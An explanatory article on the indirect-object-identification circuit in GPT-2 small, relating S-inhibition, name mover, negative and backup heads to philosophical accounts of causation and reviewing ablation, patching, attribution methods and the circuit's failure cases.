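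*Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) describes Suzy, who is flying a bomber towards a target. Hundreds of miles away, her escort Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, yet nothing travels from his shot to the bombing. Hall's informal polling found that people's intuitions about whether Billy caused the bombing vary a lot.

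Hall concludes that "cause" covers two different relations. An event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without it. An event *produces* another if it helps to bring it about, and Hall ties production to three principles:

- **Locality.** An unbroken series of intermediate events connects a cause to its effect.
- **Transitivity.** If one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.
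- **Intrinsicness.** The causal structure of a process is fixed by the process itself and the laws of nature, whatever else is going on around it.

Billy's shot breaks all three, so the bombing depends on the shot but the shot doesn't produce it. In GPT-2 small, this distinction suggests that name movers produce "Mary", while S-inhibition heads, which copy nothing, are causes only in the sense that the output depends on them.

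But the comparison with Billy isn't exact, because the transformer has no gap between the double preventer and the result. The S-inhibition heads' output enters the name mover's query, the query changes the score at "John", and that score is a term in the sum that determines Mary's weight. Every step is an actual computation, so the release chain satisfies locality. Hall's argument from intrinsicness is also weaker here, because it relies on conditions outside the process, such as whether the enemy's base was going to order an attack. In a name mover, whatever would have drawn attention to "John" is part of the same attention score.

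Transitivity is still a problem. A component could raise John's attention score by 2 and also trigger an S-inhibition head that lowers it by 2. The two effects cancel, so the component makes no difference to whether the model outputs "Mary". But the component causes the inhibition, and "Mary" depends on the inhibition, so by transitivity the component would be a cause of "Mary". Hall uses examples of this form to argue that dependence and production are different relations.

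The second "John" in an IOI sentence looks a little like such a component, because it gives the model another "John" to copy and also triggers the inhibition, but these effects don't cancel. If the sentence had ended "Susan gave a drink to" instead, nothing would have marked "John" as the wrong answer, so the model's preference for "Mary" depends on the repetition.

Hall counts dependence as a kind of causation partly because of its role in explanation and decision. Dependence is the relevant kind for anyone who wants to change a model's output. Changing what the S-inhibition heads write can make GPT-2 small answer "John" without any change to the name movers' weights.

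### A preventer that never starts

The usual counterexample to the view that double preventers are not causes is a cocked gun, which works much like the catapult. A catch called the sear holds back a spring until someone pulls the trigger, and pulling the trigger clearly causes the gun to fire. Skow takes the example from Jonathan Schaffer, who calls such cases causation by disconnection. Schaffer also counts calcium as a cause of muscle contraction, although it works by stopping a protein that would otherwise prevent the contraction. If double prevention is always causation, S-inhibition heads are causes of the output "Mary".

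Skow holds that whether a double prevention is causation depends on whether the preventer had already started. The sear was holding back the spring before anyone pulled the trigger, so pulling the trigger interrupts a prevention in progress, which Skow counts as causation. The enemy pilot had not begun to interfere with Suzy's mission when Billy shot him down, so Billy blocked a prevention before it started, which Skow says isn't causation.

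By this test, the S-inhibition heads block rather than interrupt. They write in layers 7 and 8, before any name mover has computed its attention, and each name mover computes its weights only once, so "John" never holds a large share of the attention and then loses it. "John" does take a little attention from "Mary", 0.09 in the worked example, but the S-inhibition heads don't prevent that. Head 10.7 likewise acts before 11.10 has written anything, so the sparing chain also involves blocking.

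On Skow's view, an S-inhibition head isn't a cause of "Mary" through the release chain, but only Skow's argument from transitivity fully applies here. Skow also argues that blocking leaves a gap between the double preventer and the effect, and that it works through an omission, something that fails to happen. The release chain has no such gap, and a low attention score is a computed number rather than a missing event. This makes the release chain a harder case for Skow's view than the fighter pilot example.

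At the logit level, a later head could interrupt a suppression already in progress by writing the opposite vector, but none of the four chains works this way.

### How stable the dependence is

Skow also reports James Woodward's account, which says that people judge double prevention to be causal when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would still hold under many changes in the circumstances. In one of Woodward's examples, lactose in the bacterium *E. coli* disables a protein that represses certain genes, and the genes then produce the enzymes that digest lactose. Woodward notes that genetics textbooks call this causation.

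The inhibition chain is more stable than the release chain, though both start from the same signal. Inhibition requires only that "John" would otherwise have received a lot of attention. Release also requires "Mary" to have enough weight, relative to the other words, to gain much of the attention that "John" loses. Suppose a name mover's weights are 0.05 for "Mary", 0.42 for "John" and 0.53 for the rest, and the S-inhibition heads lower John's score by 2. If each unit of attention adds 10 points to a name's logit, John's logit falls by 3.3 but Mary's rises by only 0.3, because nearly all the attention that "John" loses goes to other words. On Woodward's account, we should therefore be readier to say that the S-inhibition heads cause John's low logit than that they cause Mary's high one.

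Skow doubts that stability guides these judgements. Suppose Suzy pushes away a pillar that is propping up another, and the second pillar falls. If the room's temperature had been slightly different, a backup would have pushed the pillar away if she hadn't. The fall's dependence on her push is therefore unstable, but her push still seems to cause the fall. So stability may be more useful for describing how widely a mechanism operates than for deciding whether it is causal on one sentence.

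### Halpern's definition

Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, the cause of a particular event, doesn't distinguish production from double prevention. It requires a model made of variables and equations, which a transformer already is. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, set out its three conditions. A set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if:

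1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually hold.
2. There are alternative values $x'$, and a set of other variables $W$ held at their actual values $w$, such that setting $X$ to $x'$ makes $\varphi$ false.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Let $X$ be the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads and $\varphi$ be the outcome that "Mary" has a higher logit than "John". When Wang and colleagues inverted both signals, the average logit difference became negative. On a prompt where the sign changes, the four heads together meet the second condition with nothing else held fixed. If no smaller group would be enough, they are a cause of the model's preference for "Mary", and each head is part of that cause. Wang and colleagues replaced all four at once, so this experiment doesn't show whether fewer would be enough.

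The set $W$ works much like the frozen heads in path patching. Holding a negative head or a backup head at its actual output prevents it from compensating for the change and hiding a real cause. This could help identify name movers as causes, since removing them often makes little difference because other heads take over.

The definition's main weakness here is that whether something counts as a cause depends on which alternatives the model includes. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, illustrates this with a poisoning. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could only have given a half or a full dose, saving Bob requires changing both women's actions, so Jane is part of the cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing Julie's action alone saves him, and the third condition excludes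 Jane from the cause. Jane did the same thing in both cases, and Dyrkolbotn objects that whether she is part of the cause shouldn't depend on what Julie might have done.

Whether the S-inhibition heads count as a cause also depends on which alternative outputs are allowed. They count as a cause of the model's preference for "Mary" if the alternatives include inverted signals. If the only alternative is the right position with a random name, the average logit difference stays at 2.45, the model usually still prefers "Mary", and the heads don't count. One head's status can also depend on another head's alternatives. If some allowed output of head 8.6 could reverse the answer by itself, the third condition would rule out any larger set containing 8.6, and head 7.3 might no longer be part of a cause.

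Applying the definition to the whole circuit would mean searching $3^{26}$ (about 2.5 trillion) combinations, even with one alternative output per head, because each of the 26 heads could be part of the proposed cause, held fixed, or left to respond. Strobel and colleagues have searched spaces of up to 23 trillion combinations by ruling out many at a time, but their method looks for causes among a network's input features and relies on yes-or-no variables and a simpler type of network without attention. In their experiments, 68.7% of predictions had more than one minimal cause, so finding that the S-inhibition heads are a cause of "Mary" would not rule out other causes.

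In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) raise the concern that philosophers and computer scientists have mostly tested definitions like Halpern's on simple yes-or-no examples, and that there is less evidence that they give sensible answers when variables take many values. They instead consider all the alternative states of a system and calculate the strength of each causal link. Their framework is for systems with discrete states, so it doesn't apply directly to the continuous vectors in GPT-2 small. But a measure of strength would suit the four chains better than a yes-or-no verdict, because each chain raises or lowers a logit by some amount.

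## What happens when one of these heads is removed?

Removing a single S-inhibition head makes GPT-2 small noticeably worse at the task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a three-name prompt. Replacing an S-inhibition head lowered the logit difference by 0.5 to 1.2, depending on the head. Replacing a negative name mover raised it, by 1.25 for head 10.7 and 0.83 for 11.10. The name mover results are harder to understand because these heads do the copying, yet replacing 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference by less than 0.4, and replacing 9.6 raised it by 0.47.

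Name movers look unimportant in this test because, when one is removed, later heads change their behavior and make up for much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Removing all three name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any copying heads. They knocked out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching to the logits with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had helped slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it.

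The eight heads that Wang and colleagues named backup name movers don't all do the same thing. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly copies "John", and head 9.7 seems to subtract from "John".

Wang and colleagues could not explain the repair, including the change of sign in head 10.7. The sign may have changed because "John" occurs twice. Without the name movers' input, 10.7 attends about equally to "Mary" and the first "John". If it also attends to the second "John", it subtracts more from John's logit than from Mary's, which raises the logit difference. This is a guess, because McDougall and colleagues compared "Mary" only with the first "John".

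Wang and colleagues suggest that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. So the heads that carry out one of the two kinds of repair can form without it.

### Suppressing less and copying more

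A negative head compensates for the damage by suppressing "Mary" less, since the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, while a backup head does so by attending more to "Mary" and copying it.

To measure each head's share of the repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share of head $c$ is

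$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers the components after the name movers. The two negative heads together account for 39%. The other 61% is a net figure for everything else downstream, including the backup heads, with any component that made things worse counting against the total.

It isn't entirely clear which heads McDougall and colleagues removed for this figure. Their text describes ablating all three name movers, but the graph's caption mentions only those in layer 9. If head 10.0 stayed in place, it could have done some of the repair.

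The backup heads contribute to the repair because they are released from attention-level inhibition. In this case, the name movers inhibit the backup heads, which are copying heads.

The two kinds of repair seem to depend on different parts of the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues split the changes in the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7 into a part parallel to Mary's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. They then edited one part at a time into the queries of later heads, with the layer normalisation scale frozen. For most backup heads, leaving out the parallel part made little difference to their contributions.

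A second test also suggested that the backup heads don't detect that the model is already predicting "Mary". If they did, strengthening the part of 9.9's output along Mary's unembedding vector, which draws the negative heads' attention to "Mary", should have made the backup heads attend less to "Mary", but it didn't do so consistently. The backup heads respond to something else that the name movers write, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it is.

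### How much the backup heads take over

A head can react only to the removal of heads in earlier layers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so removing the name movers can't change their outputs. The backup heads in layer 10 can react to the removal of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can react to the removal of all three.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing each backup head twice, once in the intact model and once with all three name movers already removed. Removing a true backup should have a larger effect the second time. The table shows how much the logit difference falls when the head is removed, so a negative number means removing the head raised it.

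| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed. Among the backup heads, head 11.2, which normally favours "John", changed the most. Head 10.7 changed by 1.52, more than all eight backup heads combined (about 1.06).

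This is hard to reconcile with the idea that idle copies of the name movers become active when needed. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by how much they contributed after the knockout, not by how much they had changed, so some may have been minor copying heads all along. But Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while the results here are total effects. If head 10.10 copied "Mary" more strongly and head 11.10 then suppressed the extra copying, 10.10's direct effect would grow, but its total effect might not.

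Heads outside the circuit also affect the logit difference. Removing these 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. Removing all 144 heads therefore lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.75 from removing only the 26 heads in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues had found signs of the same problem. They removed the same heads from the full model and from the circuit and compared the logit differences, which should stay close if the circuit is complete. They then searched for the sets of heads whose removal gave the largest gap, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, with no obvious pattern.

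### Preemption and overdetermination

A counterfactual test can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same effect. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw.

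Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads as preemption because the first cause triggers something that cancels the second one's effect. As of that paper, simultaneous overdetermination had not been found in large language models. Causes in a neural network usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference even when the others are present.

GPT-2 small fits the textbook case of preemption only in part. Billy's rock does nothing to the bottle once Suzy's has hit it, but most of the backup heads already contribute a little while the name movers are working. The negative heads contribute to the repair by suppressing "Mary" less once the name movers that triggered their suppression are removed. They are closer to a guard who intercepts rocks only when Suzy is throwing, so their part of the repair isn't preemption, because no second cause of "Mary" takes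 over.

When one cause preempts another, Mueller expects simple ablation to find the first cause and miss only the backup. But if the backup fully replaces the first cause, removing the first cause changes nothing, so ablation misses both. The name movers come close to this case. Head 9.9 ranks 12th of the 144 heads by the drop that follows its removal, and 9.6 ranks 142nd, just above the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching to the logits kept the other heads from reacting.

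### Measuring a head in two directions

Mueller recommends testing a component both by removing it where it is active (noising) and by inserting its activity where it is absent (denoising). Noising is the activation patching described earlier, which inserts a head's output on a comparison prompt into a run on the original prompt. Denoising inserts the head's output on the original prompt into a run on the comparison prompt.

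Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the two tests measure different quantities. Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ the comparison prompt, $M$ the head, and $Y$ the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the logit difference on the original prompt with the head's output taken from the comparison prompt. The results of the two tests are

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

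NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the result of noising. PIE, the pure indirect effect, is the result of denoising. The gap between them is the interaction:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. It is positive if the head matters more when the rest of the model also runs on the original prompt, and negative if it matters less.

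A head that controls attention works like a gate and should have a positive interaction, while a name mover with a backup should have a negative one. Two toy circuits show why. In the first, an S-inhibition head gives the name mover from the earlier examples its logit difference of 5.8. In the second, the name mover writes the same 5.8 points, and a backup head adds 4 points to Mary's logit only if the name mover hasn't copied "Mary".

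| | S-inhibition head | Name mover with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, nothing replaced | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Original prompt, head's output replaced | 0 | 4.0 |
| Three-name prompt, head's output inserted | 0 | 5.8 |
| Three-name prompt, nothing inserted | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| PIE | 0 | 5.8 |
| INT | 5.8 | −4.0 |

Inserting the S-inhibition head's output into a prompt about Anna, Peter and Susan can't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", because neither name is in the prompt for the name movers to copy. The name mover's output already contains "Mary", so inserting it raises Mary's logit on any prompt. But removing the name mover when the model runs on the original prompt has little effect, because the backup head takes over.

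The real heads follow this pattern. The averages below come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, and rounding accounts for small mismatches.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.85 | 0.02 | −0.83 |

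Noising ranks head 8.6 first among the 144 heads, while denoising ranks it 133rd. For 9.9, the interaction nearly cancels the pure effect. Copy suppression probably contributes to this, along with the backup heads. On a three-name prompt, 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so it does not suppress the inserted copy. On the original prompt, part of what 9.9 writes only makes 10.7 subtract more, so removing 9.9 has a smaller effect.

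The negative heads have positive interactions because removing one of them helps less than the amount it subtracts would suggest. When 10.7 is removed, 11.10 suppresses more. No attention head comes after 11.10, and its interaction is almost zero.

The harm the negative heads do also depends on the S-inhibition heads. With 8.6 already removed, the effect of removing 10.7 shrank from −1.25 to −0.62, and the effect of removing 11.10 shrank from −0.83 to −0.41. Without 8.6, the name movers copy "Mary" less selectively, so the negative heads are less likely to suppress it in particular. Head 8.6 also feeds the negative heads' queries directly, and removing whole heads doesn't separate these two routes.

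S-inhibition heads and negative heads both have positive interactions, for different reasons, so a positive interaction isn't enough to identify a head as a gate. A negative interaction isn't enough to identify a backup for the name movers either, since heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 all have one and hardly react when the name movers are removed.

The size of the interaction also depends on the comparison prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

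$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the second derivatives of the logit difference. Similar prompts make both changes small. When the comparison prompt only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. With three-name prompts, the correlation fell to 0.51.

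Agreement between the two tests isn't always a good sign, though. With swapped names, every induction head dropped out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second under noising with three-name prompts.

### Why a good score can hide missing heads

Negative and backup heads are easy to leave out of a circuit. A method that keeps the heads with the largest positive scores discards the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, and noising gives most backup heads low scores while the name movers are working. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

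Checking the finished circuit may not reveal that negative and backup heads are missing. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without them, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The circuit with all 26 heads was off by 0.46. In the simpler circuit, leaving out heads that lower the logit difference roughly offset leaving out heads that raise it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out more heads, either random sets or whole classes, the omission became visible because the full model's logit difference stayed much higher than the simpler circuit's.

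### Methods that miss attention-level inhibition

Direct logit attribution is a quick way to find out which heads matter. It multiplies each head's output by the unembedding vectors to get the head's direct contribution to each logit. This works for name movers and negative name movers, but it measures almost no contribution from an S-inhibition head, which acts mainly through another head's query.

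Edge attribution patching can in principle detect effects through queries. It scores every connection between components, or edge, without running a separate ablation for each one. For the activation $e$ that an edge carries, the score is approximately

$$\left|\,(e_{\text{ablated}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\,\right|,$$

where $L$ is the measure of the model's output. The derivative comes from the unmodified run, so the method assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the ablated value.

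Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. When they kept only about 6% of the edges, the circuit lost some of the S-inhibition heads. They recovered all four S-inhibition heads by using the attribution scores only to make a larger initial selection, then choosing the final edges by optimisation. The circuit's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 75.9%, but the run took 1,579 seconds instead of 4.

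Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to S-inhibition heads working cooperatively. The softmax suggests a more specific reason: when "John" already gets almost no attention, a small change in its attention score makes hardly any difference. A method that relies on the rate of change at the starting point therefore underestimates the inhibition, and the error grows as the inhibition gets stronger. In the earlier worked example, the heads lower John's score by 2. Undoing this reduces the logit difference by 5.8, but the rate of change predicts a reduction of only 2.8. If the heads lowered the score by 4, undoing it would reduce the logit difference by 7.1, but the predicted reduction would be only 0.9.

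Exact noising ranks head 8.6 first, which also suggests that edge attribution patching misses it because of the approximation. But edge attribution patching scores edges rather than whole heads, and 8.6's influence may be spread over many low-scoring edges. The study covers one task in one small model, so it doesn't show how often the method misses such heads elsewhere.

Attribution graphs, which trace a model's output back through the features that contributed to it, have a similar gap if they hold attention weights at their observed values. Such a graph can show that 9.9 copied "Mary", but not that 8.6 shifted 9.9's attention away from "John". It would also miss self-repair, in which changes in attention make the negative heads suppress less and the backup heads copy more. The graph would therefore predict that removing a name mover takes away the head's full contribution to the output.

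Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked on this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add the result to attribution graphs. Writing the query and the key as sums of features splits an attention score into one term for each pair of query and key features. For an S-inhibition head, the relevant pair would be its signal at END and a feature of "John" at S1.

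Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, say that earlier work had rarely linked such features to attention. They look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. HeadVis, a later Anthropic tool described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces features through both the query-key and output-value parts of a head. It also shows how a head behaves on a broad range of text, which can look quite different from its behaviour on a narrow dataset such as IOI.

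## When does attention-level inhibition fail or stay inactive?

S-inhibition heads identify the wrong name by its repetition, so even in an intact model they can fail when a sentence also repeats the right name.

### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues made such sentences by adding a short statement about IO. They put "Mary had a good day." between "John and Mary went to the store." and "John gave a bottle of milk to", so both names occurred twice before the missing word. In a control set, the middle sentence mentioned S instead, so S occurred three times and IO once.

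| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of IO | S ranked above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence isn't enough to cause the failure. But its third "John" might strengthen the inhibition and hide some harm caused by the extra sentence. A middle sentence without any name would have been a cleaner comparison.

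Wang and colleagues noticed that on these sentences the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. A head's output is a weighted sum of information from the positions it attends to, so part of the signal at END now represents "Mary" and steers the name movers away from "Mary", the right answer.

In the earlier worked example, the S-inhibition heads lower the score at S by 2. Suppose they now divide that reduction between the two names in proportion to how much they attend to each.

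| Share of the inhibition on S and IO | Scores (IO, S, rest) | Points for IO | Points for S | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on S | 2, 0, 1 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Three quarters and one quarter | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Half and half | 1, 1, 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

Diverting a quarter of the inhibition costs nearly half of the logit difference, because it both weakens the inhibition of "John" and inhibits "Mary".

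The model's S-inhibition heads differ in how far their attention is diverted from S2. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), head 8.6 attends about equally to S2 and the second "Mary", while 7.3 and 7.9 stay mostly on S2. Removing head 8.6 hurts performance on the ordinary task more than removing any other S-inhibition head, so diverting its attention could greatly reduce accuracy. The model still gets about three quarters of these sentences right, possibly because 7.3 and 7.9 stay mostly on S2.

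The 26-head circuit does better on these sentences than the full model. In the isolated circuit, head 8.6 favours S2 by more than two to one. This is probably because of how Wang and colleagues defined the circuit. Their circuit keeps the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, so nothing in it marks the second "Mary" as a repeat.

Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the failure. They did not use path patching on these sentences, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from the S-inhibition heads. The negative name movers might also contribute, since they can attend to "Mary" in two places. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, so the examples are only modest support for their account.

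### A repeated name that does little harm

In an informal test from 2026, an experimenter put a second "Mary" inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control sentences used a neutral word instead, such as "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of sentences.

The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, a tenth of the drop that Wang and colleagues found. The effect varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The model ranked IO above S in 95.4% of the control sentences and 94.5% of the test sentences, a difference of about one sentence.

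The model did detect the repetition. The duplicate token heads put an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57 on the first "Mary" from the second, about as much as they put on S1 from a repeated subject. In the control sentences, this weight was close to zero. The S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to S2, including the two that shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary". One didn't shift at all. The name movers still attended mostly to IO. The negative name movers shifted towards the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers did, which the experimenter can't explain.

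The experimenter concludes that marking a word as a repeat isn't enough to suppress it much. The test doesn't show what else the S-inhibition heads need, because the experimenter measured only attention and outputs, and did no patching or translation of the heads' outputs into logits.

The order of the names can't explain why the two tests gave such different results, because the second "Mary" comes before the second "John" in both. The word "Park" can't directly explain it either, because it comes after the second "Mary" and so can't affect the key at that position.

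The earlier text differs, however. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the second "Mary" opens a sentence, as the second "John" often does, while in the park sentences it follows "went to". The S-inhibition heads may therefore respond most to a repeated name in subject position. Using the same templates for both kinds of repetition would test this.

### Errors on ordinary sentences

GPT-2 small occasionally gives the wrong name even when only S is repeated. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of the 225 errors in their test set. One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model completes with "Courtney".

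The 26-head circuit fails to reproduce most of these errors, so Zhang and colleagues restored the outputs of other heads at particular positions to find what was missing. Restoring 63 of these outputs raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and reduced its agreement with the model's correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

The additions seem to supply specific information rather than a general push towards the wrong name. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Adding a fixed bonus to the subject's score reproduced only 20.4%, with nearly the same loss of correct answers.

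Zhang and colleagues use "recover" an error to mean making the circuit give the model's wrong answer, and "repair" it to mean making the right name the answer again.

The extended circuit recovered 137 more errors than the original one. To find out how, Zhang and colleagues measured how the additions had changed the part of the S-inhibition heads' output that comes from attending to S2. They then patched this change into the original circuit on the paths to the queries of the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers, leaving the keys and values unchanged. With this patch, the original circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 sentences.

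A changed inhibition signal is enough to produce most of these errors, even with every later head still in place. Because the patch reached all three kinds of receiver at once, the result doesn't show how many errors the name movers would produce on their own. The 137 sentences are also a selected group that the extended circuit already gets wrong. The 120 errors make up 53% of the model's errors in the test set.

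### How an object can weaken inhibition

Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, such as "bone". Zhang and colleagues replaced the object with "snack" in a second set of sentences and recorded the information these heads would take from that word. They inserted that information into the extended circuit while it ran on the original sentences, without changing how much the heads attended to the object. The right name again scored higher than the wrong one on 107 of the 137 sentences.

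They then repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, which undid 68 of the 107 repairs. Much of the object's effect therefore goes through the S-inhibition heads, but the other 39 repairs didn't need any change in them.

Word order limits how this can work. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the object comes after S2, so it can't change what the model has stored at S2. It can still change how much the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, by changing their queries at END. If they attend to S2 less, they send a weaker signal and the name movers attend more to the subject. In templates that mention the object before S2, it could also affect what the heads read at S2.

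Wang and colleagues found no earlier head with a significant effect on these queries, but they averaged over sentences that the model nearly always gets right, so they could have missed an effect that occurs only when the model makes an error.

Zhang and colleagues found a second cause of errors that doesn't involve the S-inhibition heads. The extension restores five first-layer heads at the IO position. Together with later MLPs, these heads change the keys there. The name movers then attend less to IO and the negative name movers attend more to it, both of which favour the subject. Patching only the name movers' keys at IO reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching only the keys at either mention of the subject reproduced none.

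Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors can arise from either cause, so finding one sufficient cause for them doesn't rule out the other. The study also doesn't identify which property of an object matters, and it traces the errors through only one extension of one circuit.

Another study found an even larger effect of the object, but its connection to inhibition is doubtful. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences covering eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 7.5% of the others. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3% across five randomly generated sets of sentences.

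Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the indirect object as a failure, even if it wasn't the subject. After "gave the keys to", a natural next word is "the", as in "the keys to the house". This would count as a failure even if the model had inhibited the subject perfectly.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". When they removed it from the input to layer 8, accuracy on these sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. They did not measure the S-inhibition heads, so their study supports the finding that objects matter but doesn't show that inhibition is the reason.

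### A task where inhibition doesn't help

Inhibition heads can also fail to help because a task gives them no clear target. Merullo and colleagues found this in GPT-2 medium on the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt starts with a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

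Merullo and colleagues compared the model's most important heads for this task and for IOI, and found that 25 of 32 were the same. These include the main mover heads, which copy colours here instead of names. The largest difference is in how the mover heads find the right word.

In IOI sentences, the repeated word is the wrong answer, but in Colored Objects it is the object in the question and points to the right answer. Three heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, attend to this object from the last position and help direct the mover heads to its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of random guessing.

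The inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 are active in this task, but their signal is of little use. They attend to all the colours in the question, including the right one, and to the answer in the solved example. Replacing their outputs raised the logit difference by about 1 to 3%. The negative mover head 19.1 is closer to inactive. It attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is doing very little.

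Merullo and colleagues suggest that information on which object the question asks about arrives too late for the inhibition heads. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so head 12.3, for example, receives only part of what the content gatherers write. Merullo and colleagues speculate that a deeper model might have inhibition heads late enough to use the information.

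### Making the inhibition heads act

If the inhibition heads fail only because they attend to the wrong places, making them attend to the incorrect colours should help. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two incorrect colours, without changing any weights.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
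| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention caused no new mistakes. The gain shows that the later parts of the network can use a correct signal once they receive one. But the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the gain isn't evidence that the model can find the wrong colours by itself.

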